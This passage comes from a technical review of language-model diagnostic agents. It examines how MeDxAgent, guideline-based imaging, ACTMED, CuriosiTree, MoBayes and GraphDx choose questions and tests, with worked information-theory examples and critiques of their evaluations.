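Starting at turn 10 gained about one percentage point, and starting at turn 2 lost 17. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the loss to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to an early guess. Suppose that after one or two exchanges the agent's list for the man with chest pain is a heart attack, a strained muscle and acid reflux. If it asks only questions that separate these three, it may never ask about a swollen leg or a recent long flight, either of which would point to a clot. It would then miss the diagnosis even though every question followed from its differential.

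Another component, the Evidence Gap agent, lists the missing information that would best support or rule out each diagnosis. When Sanghvi and colleagues added it on its own, the patient said "I don't know" much less often, but accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.6%. They explain that the system tended to ask for evidence supporting the leading diagnosis, so when that diagnosis was wrong, it collected more and more detail about the wrong disease.

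The same component helped as part of the full system, which also includes a summary of the conversation, a panel of ten simulated doctors and a knowledge graph. Removing it lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 55.5%. A wider range of suggested diagnoses may have kept the component from pursuing only one.

With GPT-4o, the full MeDxAgent system scored 10.3 percentage points higher than the basic version, which got 47.1%. GPT-4o scored 66.8% when it received the whole case at once, so MeDxAgent closed about half of the gap. The gains were smaller with newer models: 2.3 points for Grok-4.1 and 3.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the published case reports from PubMed, the full system lowered both newer models' scores by more than five points each. Sanghvi and colleagues had designed the prompts around GPT-4o and did not adjust them for the other models.

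Turn 10 would be a poor rule for ordering tests, because ten broad rounds of tests would be expensive and produce many false alarms, while ten broad questions take a patient a few minutes. It would be more practical to take a thorough history first, as MAI-DxO did with the woman's 15 questions, and only then require each test to fit the differential.

### Orders based on imaging guidelines

An agent can also take its reason for a scan from a guideline. The American College of Radiology's Appropriateness Criteria rate the scans that doctors might order in common situations. In June 2024, they covered 224 topics, such as "Suspected Pulmonary Embolism" and "Chronic cough". Few doctors consult them, and in one survey, fewer than 1% turned to them first when ordering a scan.

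Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, split the choice of scan into two steps. A language model reads a one-sentence description of the patient and picks the closest guideline topic. For example, the right topic for a 49-year-old smoker with four months of breathlessness and a dry cough is "Chronic cough". An ordinary computer program, rather than the language model, then looks up the scans that the guideline recommends for the chosen topic.

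With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, this method was at least 40% more accurate than asking the model to name a scan directly. It also reduced both unnecessary and missed scans. However, the same guideline supplied the recommendations and the answer key, so being able to look up the answer gave the model a clear advantage.

Asking Claude to reason step by step improved its choice of topic but did not significantly change how accurately it chose scans. Yao and colleagues found that its wrong topics were often close to the right ones and led to the same scan. For example, if it confused a blunt injury with a penetrating one, the guideline still recommended the same set of X-rays. Choosing the correct scan is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the case.

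Yao and colleagues also compared the method with doctors' actual orders, using 117 scenarios from 100 admissions to a Boston hospital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.0%, Llama 3 61.5% and the doctors 39.3%. Rates of unnecessary and missed imaging were similar for all three.

The comparison favors the models. They saw only the history and vital signs, and the answer key gave the best scan at that point. The doctors' orders came from discharge summaries, which cover the whole hospital stay and may include scans ordered because of later findings. The doctors also did not have to follow this guideline. The two models' choices overlapped by about 65% with each other but only about 10% with the doctors' choices, so the models and doctors may partly have been answering different questions.

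In a separate experiment, 23 medical students and 7 resident physicians each chose scans for 50 simulated patients, at about one a minute. They saw Claude's suggestion for a random half of the cases. They were right 15.8% of the time without the suggestion and 25.0% with it. The scores are low partly because participants had to choose from a menu of 1,150 imaging studies.

### Training a model on the guideline's reasons

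In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) trained a model to reproduce the guideline's reasoning as well as its recommendations. Given a condition and a scan, the model rates the scan as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate, and explains why. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and about 1,800 expert ratings covering 30 conditions. During training, the model answered each question several times and learned from how each answer scored relative to the others.

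Their main version scores an answer as follows:

reward = (1 if the rating is correct, otherwise 0) × average similarity to the experts' reasons

To calculate the similarity, a program takes each sentence of the experts' reasoning, finds the sentence in the model's reasoning that is closest in meaning, and averages the scores. A good explanation earns nothing if the rating is wrong, and a correct rating earns little if the explanation is unlike the experts'. (There is also a small reward for using the right format.)

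The performance measure was the average of the F1 scores for the three ratings, so that the most common rating didn't dominate. A model trained only to give the right rating in the right format scored 33.5%. Adding summaries of the studies the guideline cites raised this to 45.6%, and adding the reward for reasoning raised it to 51.6%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from giving the model the evidence. On four conditions it hadn't seen in training, the model scored 44.5%, compared with 51.7% for a much larger version of Llama that had no special training.

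The reward trains the model to write reasons that resemble an expert's, whether or not those reasons led to its rating. This makes the reward less useful for studying ungrounded orders. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that similarity scores can also miss logical errors.

### A guideline's reason and a patient's reason

A guideline can justify a scan without reference to the patient's differential. The topic "Chronic cough" names a complaint, and the guideline recommends the same first scan whether the doctor suspects lung cancer or asthma. "Suspected Pulmonary Embolism" names a disease, but the recommendation still depends on how likely that disease is, so the guideline divides the topic into four situations. For example, it recommends no scan for a patient with a low or intermediate probability of a clot and a negative D-dimer, but recommends one when the probability is high.

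Yao and colleagues needed a single answer for each topic, so they kept only the high-probability version. If their system assigned the man with chest pain to this topic, it would recommend a scan straight away, even though his chance of a clot is only 20% and he should have a D-dimer first. The order would come from a respected guideline and match a disease on his differential, but it would not be based on his probability of having that disease.

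*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* makes a similar criticism of guidelines in general, describing them as based on populations and often inefficient for individuals. Guidelines are still useful as a check. An agent could estimate the probability of each disease for its patient, then use those estimates to find the part of the guideline that applies. The order would then have a reason specific to the patient, and checking it against the guideline could catch a poor test chosen for a sensible reason.

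### Reasons written for orders already chosen

One objection to all of these methods is that a model can write a plausible reason for a test it would have ordered anyway. An agent that orders a scan for everyone with chest pain could still fill in the three-line form correctly by listing pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis for each patient.

We can't tell from MAI-DxO's transcripts whether Dr. Test-Chooser relied on the list or went straight to the history, because the transcripts could look the same either way. Tziakouri and Menolascina's scores measure only how closely the model's reasons resemble the experts', so we can't tell from them whether the model relied on those reasons to choose its tests.

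In Yao and colleagues' system, the model picks a topic and the program looks up the scan for that topic. This rules out the problem for the lookup step, because the topic determines which scan is ordered. But the model could still have picked the topic out of habit, and its written reasoning may have played no part in that choice.

Sanghvi and colleagues come closer to testing whether an agent's questions follow from the reasons it gives. They varied whether the component that writes the questions could see the possible diagnoses. Accuracy fell sharply when it could see them from turn 2, so the change affected what the agent asked. But they changed its instructions at the same time and measured the final diagnosis, so the result doesn't show whether any particular question followed from its stated reason.

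Such experiments are quick and cheap with Decision2Care, the menu-based agent from *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. It works through a case in about two seconds, and one run over all 546 admissions cost $1.31, compared with $79.70 for the text-writing agent with Claude Sonnet 5. Removing a result and running the case again would show whether a raised D-dimer led to the CT scan, but not whether the differential did, because the system reports its differential in answer to a separate question that has no effect on the tests it orders. MAI-DxO does pass its differential from one role to another, so researchers could edit Dr. Hypothesis's list before it reaches Dr. Test-Chooser.

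## Choosing the test with the highest expected information

Calculating which test to order is meant to stop an agent from choosing out of habit and making up a reason afterwards. The agent assigns a probability to each disease in the differential, a formula is used to estimate how much each available test should reduce the uncertainty, and the agent orders the test with the highest score. A thyroid test that can't tell the suspected diseases apart should score zero.

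### Uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced in 1948. For a disease with probability *p*:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The answer is in bits. A disease with a probability of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and entropy falls to 0 as the disease becomes certain or impossible. The man with chest pain has a 20% chance of a pulmonary embolism, which gives 0.72 bits. (For a differential of several diseases, the formula adds up −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them.)

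Expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the test, with each possible result weighted by its probability. As before, a positive CT scan (a 22% chance) would raise the probability of a clot to 82%, which leaves 0.68 bits of entropy. A negative scan (78%) would lower it to 2.6%, which leaves 0.17 bits.

average entropy after the scan = 0.22 × 0.68 + 0.78 × 0.17 ≈ 0.28

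expected information gain = 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 bits

Suppose the D-dimer blood test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40. Of 1,000 men like this one, 670 would test positive, and 190 of them (28%) would have a clot. The other 330 would test negative, and 10 of them (3%) would have a clot. A positive result leaves the doctor less certain than before, because 28% is closer to 50% than the original 20% was, and the entropy rises to 0.86 bits. A negative result lowers it to 0.20 bits. On average, the D-dimer provides about 0.08 bits of information, while the thyroid test provides none.

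### Information and price

The scan provides more than five times as much information as the D-dimer. But at the prices Wu and colleagues used, $281 for the scan and $45 for a blood draw, the D-dimer provides slightly more information per dollar, with 1.8 bits per $1,000 compared with 1.6 for the scan.

Dividing by the logarithm of the price reverses the result. The logarithm of 281 is only about one and a half times the logarithm of 45, so the scan scores higher (0.078 against 0.021, with natural logarithms). This formula also fails for very cheap tests, since the logarithm of $1 is zero.

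Another option is to put a dollar value on each bit and subtract the test's price from the value of its expected information. The D-dimer then scores highest only if a bit is worth between about $556 and $662. Above that range the scan scores highest, and below it neither test is worth its price. The man's next test therefore depends on the cost formula, which can't be chosen by information theory alone.

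### Early diagnostic programs

Doctors and computer scientists tried this kind of calculation long before language models existed. In 1968, Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett described a program for sequential diagnosis that used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each disease and weighed the burden of another test against the expected harm of a wrong diagnosis. Pathfinder, a later system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, recommended which feature a pathologist should look for next.

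Someone has to supply programs like these with the frequency of each finding in each disease. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, attribute the programs' failure to catch on to a different obstacle, which is that clinicians had to enter every finding in coded form. A language model can read ordinary notes and estimate the missing probabilities, though its estimates may be poor.

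### How ACTMED chooses a test

ACTMED, the system that *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* presents, gets all of its probabilities from a language model. It considers one disease at a time and works as follows:

1. The model reads what is known about the patient and estimates the probability of the disease.
2. For each available test, the model invents ten plausible results for this patient.
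3. The system adds each invented result to the record and asks the model for the probability again.
4. It scores how far each invented result moved the probability, and averages the ten scores.
5. It divides the average by the logarithm of the test's cost.
6. It recommends the test with the highest score, a clinician reviews the choice, and the real result joins the record for the next round.

The score in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *p* is the probability before the result and *q* the probability after it:

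KL divergence = *q* log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

A positive CT scan raises the man's probability of disease from 20% to 82%, a divergence of 1.27 bits. A negative scan lowers it to 2.6%, a divergence of 0.20 bits. Weighted by the probability of each result, the two divergences average 0.44 bits, which is the scan's expected information gain.

One example from the hepatitis experiments shows how the method avoids redundant tests. At the start, the test for the liver enzyme AST had the highest score (0.316), and the test for a related enzyme, ALT, scored 0.172. After the AST result came back, the ALT score fell to 0.014, because an ALT test would mostly have repeated what the AST test had shown.

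Under the stopping rule, the agent orders another test only if at least one test has an expected KL divergence as large as that of a move from the current probability to a target probability. The target's distance from 50% is some fraction of the current probability's distance from 50%. It is unclear from the paper which side of 50% the target is on, but larger fractions led to fewer tests, which makes sense only if the target is on the opposite side from the current probability.

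On that reading, the rule would be dangerous for the man with chest pain. His probability of a clot is 20%, so the gap is 30 points. With a fraction of one half, the target is 65%, and moving from 20% to 65% is a divergence of 0.69 bits. The CT scan would provide only 0.44 bits, so the agent would stop and conclude that he has no clot, even though one in five men like him has one.

### When the probabilities don't add up

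ACTMED's developers chose KL divergence over entropy because they worried that entropy rewards tests that leave a confident but wrong belief unchanged. In their example, a patient has a 10% chance of disease, and a good test might raise it to 60%. An entropy score would seem to penalize this test because the diagnosis is less certain at 60% than at 10%.

The example leaves out the negative result. A test that can raise the probability from 10% to 60% must also be able to lower it, because the average probability after the test, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal 10%. Suppose a negative result lowers the probability to 2%. Then a positive result must have about a 14% chance, and the expected information gain is 0.21 bits, well above the zero bits expected from a useless test.

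The two scores are in fact identical whenever the later probabilities average back to the earlier one, as they must under Bayes' rule. For the CT scan, 22% of 82% plus 78% of 2.6% is 20%. When the probabilities don't average back, the scores differ by:

(average later probability − earlier probability) × log((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

A language model's estimates can fail this check because the model makes each one separately. They fail it in the paper's worked example, a patient with an estimated 20% chance of chronic kidney disease. A high creatinine would raise this to 65%, and a normal creatinine would raise it to 22%. If every result makes the disease more likely, the first estimate should have been higher. Both 65% and 22% are closer to 50% than 20% is, so an entropy score for creatinine would be negative. Its KL score is 0.134, so it ranks above sodium, which scores 0.056.

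KL divergence gave higher accuracy than entropy in all six comparisons, by between 0.5 and 6.9 percentage points. But if the model's probability estimates had been consistent, the two methods would have chosen the same tests, apart from chance variation in the ten invented results. The difference in accuracy may therefore be a sign that the estimates are inconsistent.

Unlike a change in entropy, KL divergence can also never be negative, so random variation in the model's estimates raises a test's score. If the model's estimate varied between 15% and 25% after an irrelevant thyroid result, the test would score about 0.01 bits instead of zero. A sensible minimum score would exclude the test, but an agent that always ordered the top-scoring test would eventually order it.

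In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) trace this inconsistency to how language models produce probabilities. A system can ask the model for a disease and then for a test result given that disease, or for a result and then for the disease given that result. In a proper probability model, both orders give the same joint probabilities, but in a language model they generally don't. ACTMED uses the second order. Choudhury and colleagues found that the first worked much better in a guessing game, though they expect the second to suit problems where the answer is simpler than the evidence. ACTMED's yes-or-no question about a disease may be such a problem.

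### ACTMED's results

The method depends on the invented results being realistic. ACTMED's developers compared them with the real results using a normalized distance that is 0 for a perfect match. For GPT-4o, the average distance was 0.082 for kidney disease, 0.110 for diabetes and 0.130 for hepatitis C. The smaller GPT-4o mini did the same or slightly worse.

These figures compare whole sets of results, so they don't show that the model can predict results for a particular patient. A simulator that ignored the patient and drew at random from everyone's real results would score almost perfectly but be useless for choosing tests. Weaker models made more obvious errors. BioMistral-7B generated fractional numbers of past pregnancies, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model often gave the same value ten times.

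The main experiments allowed three tests per patient. They compared ACTMED with four alternatives: giving the model every result, letting it choose each test itself, having it fix three tests in advance, and choosing at random. With GPT-4o, accuracy was as follows:

| | All results | ACTMED | Model's own choice | Fixed in advance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
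| Hepatitis C | 80.7% | 83.9% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| Diabetes | 59.2% | 66.8% | 55.0% | 54.8% | 58.1% |
| AgentClinic cases | 71.9% | 74.6% | 68.1% | 72.3% | 64.0% |

The kidney disease task was too easy to show whether ACTMED's way of choosing tests helps, because randomly chosen tests were enough. The hepatitis C data provide the best evidence for ACTMED, but they cover only 56 patients and 56 healthy people.

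The diabetes result is much weaker than it looks, because ACTMED was barely more accurate than a program that answered "no" every time. The reported precision and recall imply that about 35% of the 768 women had diabetes, so such a program would have been right about 65% of the time. GPT-4o gave women without diabetes an average risk of 55%, so many of them were above the 50% cutoff and were wrongly classified as having diabetes.

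A fairer measure here is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. For diabetes, the AUC was 0.803 with ACTMED, 0.783 when the model chose the tests itself, and 0.815 when it had all the results. Most of ACTMED's apparent advantage over using all the results therefore came from where the 50% cut-off happened to fall.

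The AgentClinic cases come from a benchmark of simulated patients with many different diseases. For the ACTMED evaluation, each case was paired with a healthy version in which normal laboratory values replaced the abnormal ones. The agent received the suspected diagnosis and had to say whether it was right, so it never had to form a differential diagnosis. ACTMED had the highest accuracy on these cases, but the tests fixed in advance gave a higher AUC (0.838 against ACTMED's 0.791).

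In the diabetes data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini almost always picked glucose, body mass index and insulin when they chose for themselves, whatever the earlier results showed. This looks like the fixed battery of tests that Wu and colleagues saw in chest pain. ACTMED's calculation made the choices vary much more from patient to patient, without any change to the model.

The stopping rule reduced the number of tests with little loss of accuracy. With the strictest setting, GPT-4o used an average of 1.0 tests for kidney disease with 99.6% accuracy, 2.3 for hepatitis C with 81.6%, and 1.7 for diabetes with 68.4%. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of ACTMED's choices and risk updates reasonable, but the paper reports no such ratings for the other methods.

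All of these experiments gave every test the same cost, so they did not evaluate the division by the logarithm. Scoring one test took about 20 seconds, so an agent choosing among ten blood tests would need more than three minutes per decision if it scored them one after another, or about nine minutes for three rounds. Scoring them all at the same time would be much faster but would not reduce the total computation.

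### CuriosiTree

*The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CuriosiTree, which chooses among different kinds of action, whereas ACTMED chooses only among tests. On each turn, a language model lists the most likely diagnoses and proposes 20 actions: five lines of reasoning, five Wikipedia searches, five questions for the patient and five laboratory tests. Each line of reasoning or search carries a penalty of 1 point, each question 2 points and each test 3 points.

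For each question or test, the model imagines the answer once for every disease on the list, as if the patient had that disease. It then marks which diseases are still logically possible. The score is:

−log(share of diseases still possible) − 0.1 × cost

Suppose the list is a heart attack, an embolism and a strained muscle, all equally likely. If the man has an embolism, the CT scan shows a clot and leaves one of the three diagnoses. If he has either of the others, the scan is clear and leaves two. The expected information is 0.64 with natural logarithms, or 0.34 after subtracting the test's cost of 0.30. A thyroid test has the same cost but rules out none of the three, so it scores −0.30.

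Counting eliminated diseases is simple, but it ignores much medical evidence. A raised D-dimer makes a clot somewhat more likely without ruling anything out, so it would score zero before the deduction for cost. The average also weights every listed disease equally, so a disease with a 2% probability counts as much as one with 60%.

Cooper and colleagues tested CuriosiTree with Llama 3.1 70B on ten diagnoses, with 50 simulated consultations for each. For lupus, the example they highlight, it reached the right diagnosis more often and at lower cost than choosing at random or letting the model rate its own options. A language model that knew the diagnosis generated the patients and their test results, and the patient descriptions tended to resemble textbook cases.

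In the lupus consultations, CuriosiTree's reasoning steps reduced the entropy of the differential in 62% of cases, even though the patient had supplied nothing new. In one successful run, the agent asked two questions, restated the same facts three times, looked up the patient's butterfly-shaped rash and diagnosed lupus without ordering a test. The agent could become more confident without new evidence for less than the cost of a blood test. Zeng and colleagues designed their monitor to catch this kind of early confidence.

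### Later systems

The clearest evidence that the calculation itself helps comes from Choudhury and colleagues, who had language models play 20 Questions, a game of identifying something by asking yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o identified 45% of 100 animals when it made up each question, and 70% when it chose the question it rated most informative from a list of candidates. The success rate rose to 93% when a program calculated each candidate's expected information gain and chose the highest. GPT-4o could evidently supply useful probabilities but was poor at using them to choose a question.

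Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, applied the idea to questions for patients, using Llama 3.3 70B and 469 cases. Their version of entropy treats related diseases as partly the same, so the agent doesn't waste questions on telling two kinds of pneumonia apart while an embolism is still possible. With most of each case hidden, MedClarify was right 5.7 percentage points more often than a system that chose its follow-up questions without the calculation, and it asked slightly fewer. (The 27-point gain in the paper's abstract is over a model that couldn't ask anything.)

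Kesmen and colleagues go furthest in separating the calculation from the language model. In their system, MoBayes, the model only converts the patient's answers into data and words the next question. A separate program holds a table of diseases and findings, updates the probabilities and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. The language model never sees the probabilities. The question is therefore guaranteed to follow from the differential, whereas in ACTMED the model's old habits could affect the numbers it supplies.

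MoBayes, with the small GPT-5.4 nano as its reader, diagnosed 78% of 50 synthetic patients correctly, while the much larger GPT-5.4 diagnosed 60% on its own. The comparison favored MoBayes because its table came from over a million records in the same synthetic collection. MoBayes still led by 76% to 60% on a second benchmark of simulated consultations, where a language model had written the table. But in a larger comparison on that benchmark, MoBayes diagnosed 70% of 100 cases correctly, while a version of an earlier system, MEDDxAgent, diagnosed 80%.

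Two further papers use training to try to reduce the compute the calculation needs or improve its accuracy. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model to imitate the calculation instead of running it on every turn, but the skill didn't carry over to tasks left out of the training. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) trains one model to estimate beliefs and another to predict the outcomes of biology experiments. Together, the two models chose experiments that yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those chosen by the best prompted model. The paper measured that information with the same belief model that guided the choices, which probably favored its method.

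### Poor probabilities

All of these scores depend on the starting probability. If the agent put the man's chance of a clot at 2% instead of 20%, the expected information from the CT scan would fall from 0.44 bits to 0.06, and the agent might well order a different test. That order would be fully consistent with the agent's differential, but the patient could still miss the scan he needed.

Choudhury and colleagues found that language models put far too much probability on a few possibilities, and that GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that earlier replies had ruled out. They instead had the model list many candidates, removed those that contradicted an earlier reply, and gave the rest equal probability. When they used GPT-4o's own probabilities, success at guessing animals fell from 93% to 25%. Equal probabilities suit a guessing game but would be a poor starting point in a clinic, where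 a strained muscle is much more common than a torn aorta.

Kesmen and colleagues give the language model a smaller role. The model uses a five-step scale, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", to rate how sure a patient sounded, and the program converts the label to a number. The other probabilities come from the table, which researchers can check against real patients.

### Looking one test ahead

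ACTMED, CuriosiTree and MoBayes all score only the next step, so they can miss a good sequence that starts with a weak test. Suppose the doctor orders a D-dimer for all 1,000 men and scans only the 670 with a positive result. If the two tests' errors are independent, this sequence gains 0.44 bits on average, the same as scanning everyone. It costs $233 per man instead of $281, and 330 men avoid the scan. An agent that compared only the first steps would expect 0.08 bits from the D-dimer and 0.44 from the scan, so it would choose the scan unless the difference in price outweighed the difference in information.

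The computation grows quickly with each further step of looking ahead. With ten tests and ten simulated results for each, the first step takes 100 results and the second takes another 9,000. Even for a single step, Tan and colleagues consider a full calculation of a test's value too slow for live use and replace it with a faster approximation.

### Information that changes no treatment

The two ways of testing the 1,000 men provide the same information but lead to different outcomes. Scanning everyone misses 20 clots and raises 40 false alarms, while starting with the D-dimer misses 29 clots and raises 24 false alarms. The two are equally good when measured by entropy, but a doctor wouldn't consider them equal, because an untreated clot can kill.

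In 1980, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed an approach based on treatment. A doctor can leave the patient untreated, treat at once, or test and treat only if the result is positive. Testing is the best choice only between two probabilities:

lower threshold = (false positive rate × harm of treatment + harm of test) ÷ (false positive rate × harm of treatment + sensitivity × benefit of treatment)

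upper threshold = (specificity × harm of treatment − harm of test) ÷ (specificity × harm of treatment + (1 − sensitivity) × benefit of treatment)

The benefit of treatment is how much it helps someone who has the disease, and its harm is how much it hurts someone who doesn't. Suppose that treating a clot brings 10 units of benefit, giving blood thinners to someone without a clot does 1 unit of harm, and the scan itself does 0.05 units of harm. The lower threshold is then about 1% and the upper one about 46%. The man's 20% probability falls between them, so he should have the scan.

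If the chance of a clot is 60%, the doctor should start treatment without waiting for the scan, since even a negative result would leave a 14% chance, enough to justify treatment. Yet the scan would provide 0.59 bits of information at 60%, more than the 0.44 it would provide at 20%. An agent that maximized information would therefore favor the scan more at 60%, where the result couldn't change what the doctor does.

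The thresholds differ for every disease and treatment, and setting them requires numerical estimates of benefit and harm, which are harder to get than a price. ACTMED instead uses 50% for every disease, and MoBayes stops at the same level of confidence whether the suspected condition is a heart attack or a strained muscle.

### A disease missing from the list

Suppose the agent's differential for the man is a heart attack or a strained muscle, at 50% each, but he actually has an embolism. The CT angiogram has close to zero expected information, because neither disease on the list would make it show a clot. The agent orders a troponin instead, which comes back normal, and raises the probability of a strained muscle to 95%. The entropy of the differential has fallen from 1 bit to 0.29, so the workup is going well by the agent's own measure, and the agent may send him home.

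Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that CuriosiTree assumes the true diagnosis is on its list. MoBayes can diagnose only the diseases in its table, and it gives no diagnosis when none of them reaches the required probability. This protects some patients, but not the man in the example, whose wrong diagnosis reached a probability of 95%.

A better defense is to reserve some probability for diseases that aren't on the list, as *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* does. Suppose the agent gives the two listed diseases 40% each and "something else" 20%, and the man's blood oxygen is then found to be low. If low blood oxygen occurs in 5% of patients with either listed disease and 30% of patients with something else, the probability of "something else" rises to 60%, and the agent should rewrite its list. The 30% is the weak point because the agent has to guess how often a finding occurs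 in diseases it hasn't named.

The list can also change as the case goes on. *CA-BED* (2026), a method for choosing questions in conversations, needs a list at the start but lets a language model revise it when something unexpected comes up. On each turn, Wong and colleagues' MedClarify considers questions that could refute the leading diagnosis, questions that could confirm less likely ones, and one exploratory question.

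In one example, a 50-year-old man has severe pain in his lower chest. The system without the calculation asked all ten of its questions about causes in the chest and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify also asked about nausea, vomiting and alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis. MedClarify still had to generate those questions before the formula could choose them.

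## Restricting test choice with a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph can supply candidate tests and questions, so that a language model doesn't have to think of them. If the graph links diseases to findings and findings to tests, a program can start from the diseases on the differential and collect the tests that bear on them. For the man with chest pain, one path through such a graph would be:

pulmonary embolism → clot in a lung artery → CT angiogram

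A doctor who questions the scan can follow the links back to the suspected disease and see what the scan is meant to detect. The graph has no such path from an embolism, a heart attack or a strained muscle to a thyroid test, so the program would never propose that test.

Longer paths are much less useful as reasons. An embolism and an overactive thyroid can both cause a fast heart rate, so a path of four nodes connects the embolism to the thyroid test: embolism, fast heart rate, overactive thyroid, thyroid test. In a large graph, common findings like this connect almost every node to every other within a few links. This is also a problem for RAC, because it counts links. A path explains an order only if it goes directly from a suspected disease to a finding, and from that finding to a test.

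Developers paste these paths into the prompt as text, use them to rank the available tests, or forbid any test order that has no path.

### Graph text in the prompt

*Research on Physical Examination Item Recommendation System*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, describes a system that recommends examinations for hospital inpatients by adding text from a knowledge graph to the prompt. The Chinese medical graph contains 8,807 diseases and 3,353 examinations. A language model picks out the diseases and abnormal results in a patient's record, and a program looks up the examinations linked to them and keeps the five most useful paths through the graph. Qwen-7B, a small model from Alibaba, then recommends examinations based on the record and these paths.

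Doctors reviewed the recommendations for 500 inpatients. They deleted 12.58% of the items as redundant when Qwen-7B worked alone and 8.39% when it used the graph. This is a drop of 4.2 percentage points, or about a third of the redundant items, though Zhang and colleagues report it as a 4.2% reduction in redundant tests. The doctors also added fewer missing items (7.44 per 100 recommended, down from 9.2), so the system didn't improve simply by recommending less. The recommendations were based on stored records, and the study did not follow any patient through the tests.

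In the worked example, a 68-year-old man has diabetes, high blood pressure and a lung nodule. The graph links high blood pressure to thickening of the heart muscle, and links that thickening to an ultrasound of the heart, which the system recommends. The system also recommends blood tests for tumor markers, although none of the paths it retrieved leads to them. Qwen-7B supplied that recommendation and its reason without the graph. Most of the other recommendations look for complications of diseases the man already has, which is easier than diagnosing a new patient.

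In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) use text from a knowledge graph to choose questions instead of tests. They built the graph from the history-taking sections of a Korean textbook for medical students, leaving out the sections on examinations. It links 338 diseases to symptoms, causes and risk factors. On each turn, a trained classifier estimates the probability of every disease and picks the top two. A program collects the symptoms and risk factors of these two, other diseases that share them, and the features of those other diseases. It then drops the least likely diseases, turns the remaining information into sentences and adds them to the prompt.

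Adding related diseases to the prompt helps when the differential is missing the right one. If the agent suspects only a heart attack and a strained muscle, the graph can add embolism because it also causes chest pain. In Won and colleagues' best setup, the classifier's top two diseases included the right one 25.6% of the time, while the larger piece of the graph included it 55.9% of the time. The prompt still lacked the right disease in over 40% of cases.

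They tested the system on 275 simulated patients who were based on emergency records and described their symptoms vaguely. GPT-4.1-mini's first-listed diagnosis was correct 14.2% of the time on its own, 21.8% with the graph, and 24.3% with the graph and the classifier. The scores are low partly because the agent had to diagnose from conversation alone. The graph also roughly doubled the conversation's length, from 7.5 turns to 14.1 with the full system, so some of the improvement may come from asking more questions.

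### How GraphDx builds its graph

Tan and colleagues go further in GraphDx, which ranks the tests. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write the whole graph from a list of diseases. For each disease, the model listed the important symptoms, test results and risk factors, along with the tests that directly confirm each one. They instructed it not to list every test for the disease, so each test had to be attached to a finding.

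The model also chooses one of four labels for how typical a finding is of the disease, and a program converts the label to a weight:

- Almost always present: 4
- Often present: 1.5
- Often absent: −1.5
- Almost never present: −4

Tan and colleagues use broad labels because language models can't reliably give exact probabilities. The model then merges different names for the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A condition can be both a disease and a finding. For example, heart failure has its own symptoms and can also be a sign of kidney disease.

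Finally, the model rates each test's cost from 1 to 5 and its invasiveness as 1, 1.5 or 2. It also scores each link between a test and a finding, giving 1 if the test shows the finding directly and 0.5 if it gives only indirect support.

### How GraphDx ranks diseases and tests

After each reply or test result, a language model lists the new findings and marks them present or absent. A program then scores each disease without any further help from the model:

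disease score = weights of findings present − 0.6 × weights of findings absent

If breathlessness is often present in embolism, its presence in a patient adds 1.5 points to the score for embolism, and its absence subtracts 0.9. The rule works less well for findings that a disease almost never causes. If the entry for embolism lists a rash as almost never present, the absence of a rash adds 2.4 points, although most people with chest pain have no rash, whatever is wrong with them.

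The program next decides which unknown findings are worth checking. For the diseases with the highest scores, it calculates:

value of a finding = sum of (size of disease score × size of weight) + α × variance of the weights

The sum favors findings connected to the leading diseases, whether they make those diseases more or less likely. The variance favors findings that differ between them, and α sets the weight of this difference.

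Suppose the man's heart attack score is 4 and his embolism score is 3. A raised troponin can occur in both, so give it a weight of 2 for each. ST elevation, a pattern on the electrocardiogram that often indicates a heart attack, has a weight of 2 for heart attack and −1 for embolism. (These are round numbers, not GraphDx's own weights.)

value of troponin = 4 × 2 + 3 × 2 + α × 0 = 14

value of ST elevation = 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 + α × 2.25 = 11 + 2.25α

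Troponin ranks higher unless α is more than about 1.33. Yet with equal weights, a raised troponin can't help tell the two diseases apart, and its expected information gain would be zero if they were the only possibilities. Tan and colleagues list the weights and the 0.6 penalty but give no value for α, so it is unclear which of the two findings GraphDx would rank higher.

The same thing can happen with GraphDx's real weights. A finding that is almost always present in both diseases scores 28, while one that is almost always present in heart attack but often absent in embolism scores 20.5 + 7.56α. The shared finding scores higher unless α is at least about 1. At any positive α, a finding that separates the diseases with equal and opposite weights, such as 1.5 and −1.5, scores higher than one with a weight of 1.5 for both.

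The last formula converts findings into tests:

utility of a test = sum of (value of each finding × directness) ÷ (1 + cost × invasiveness)

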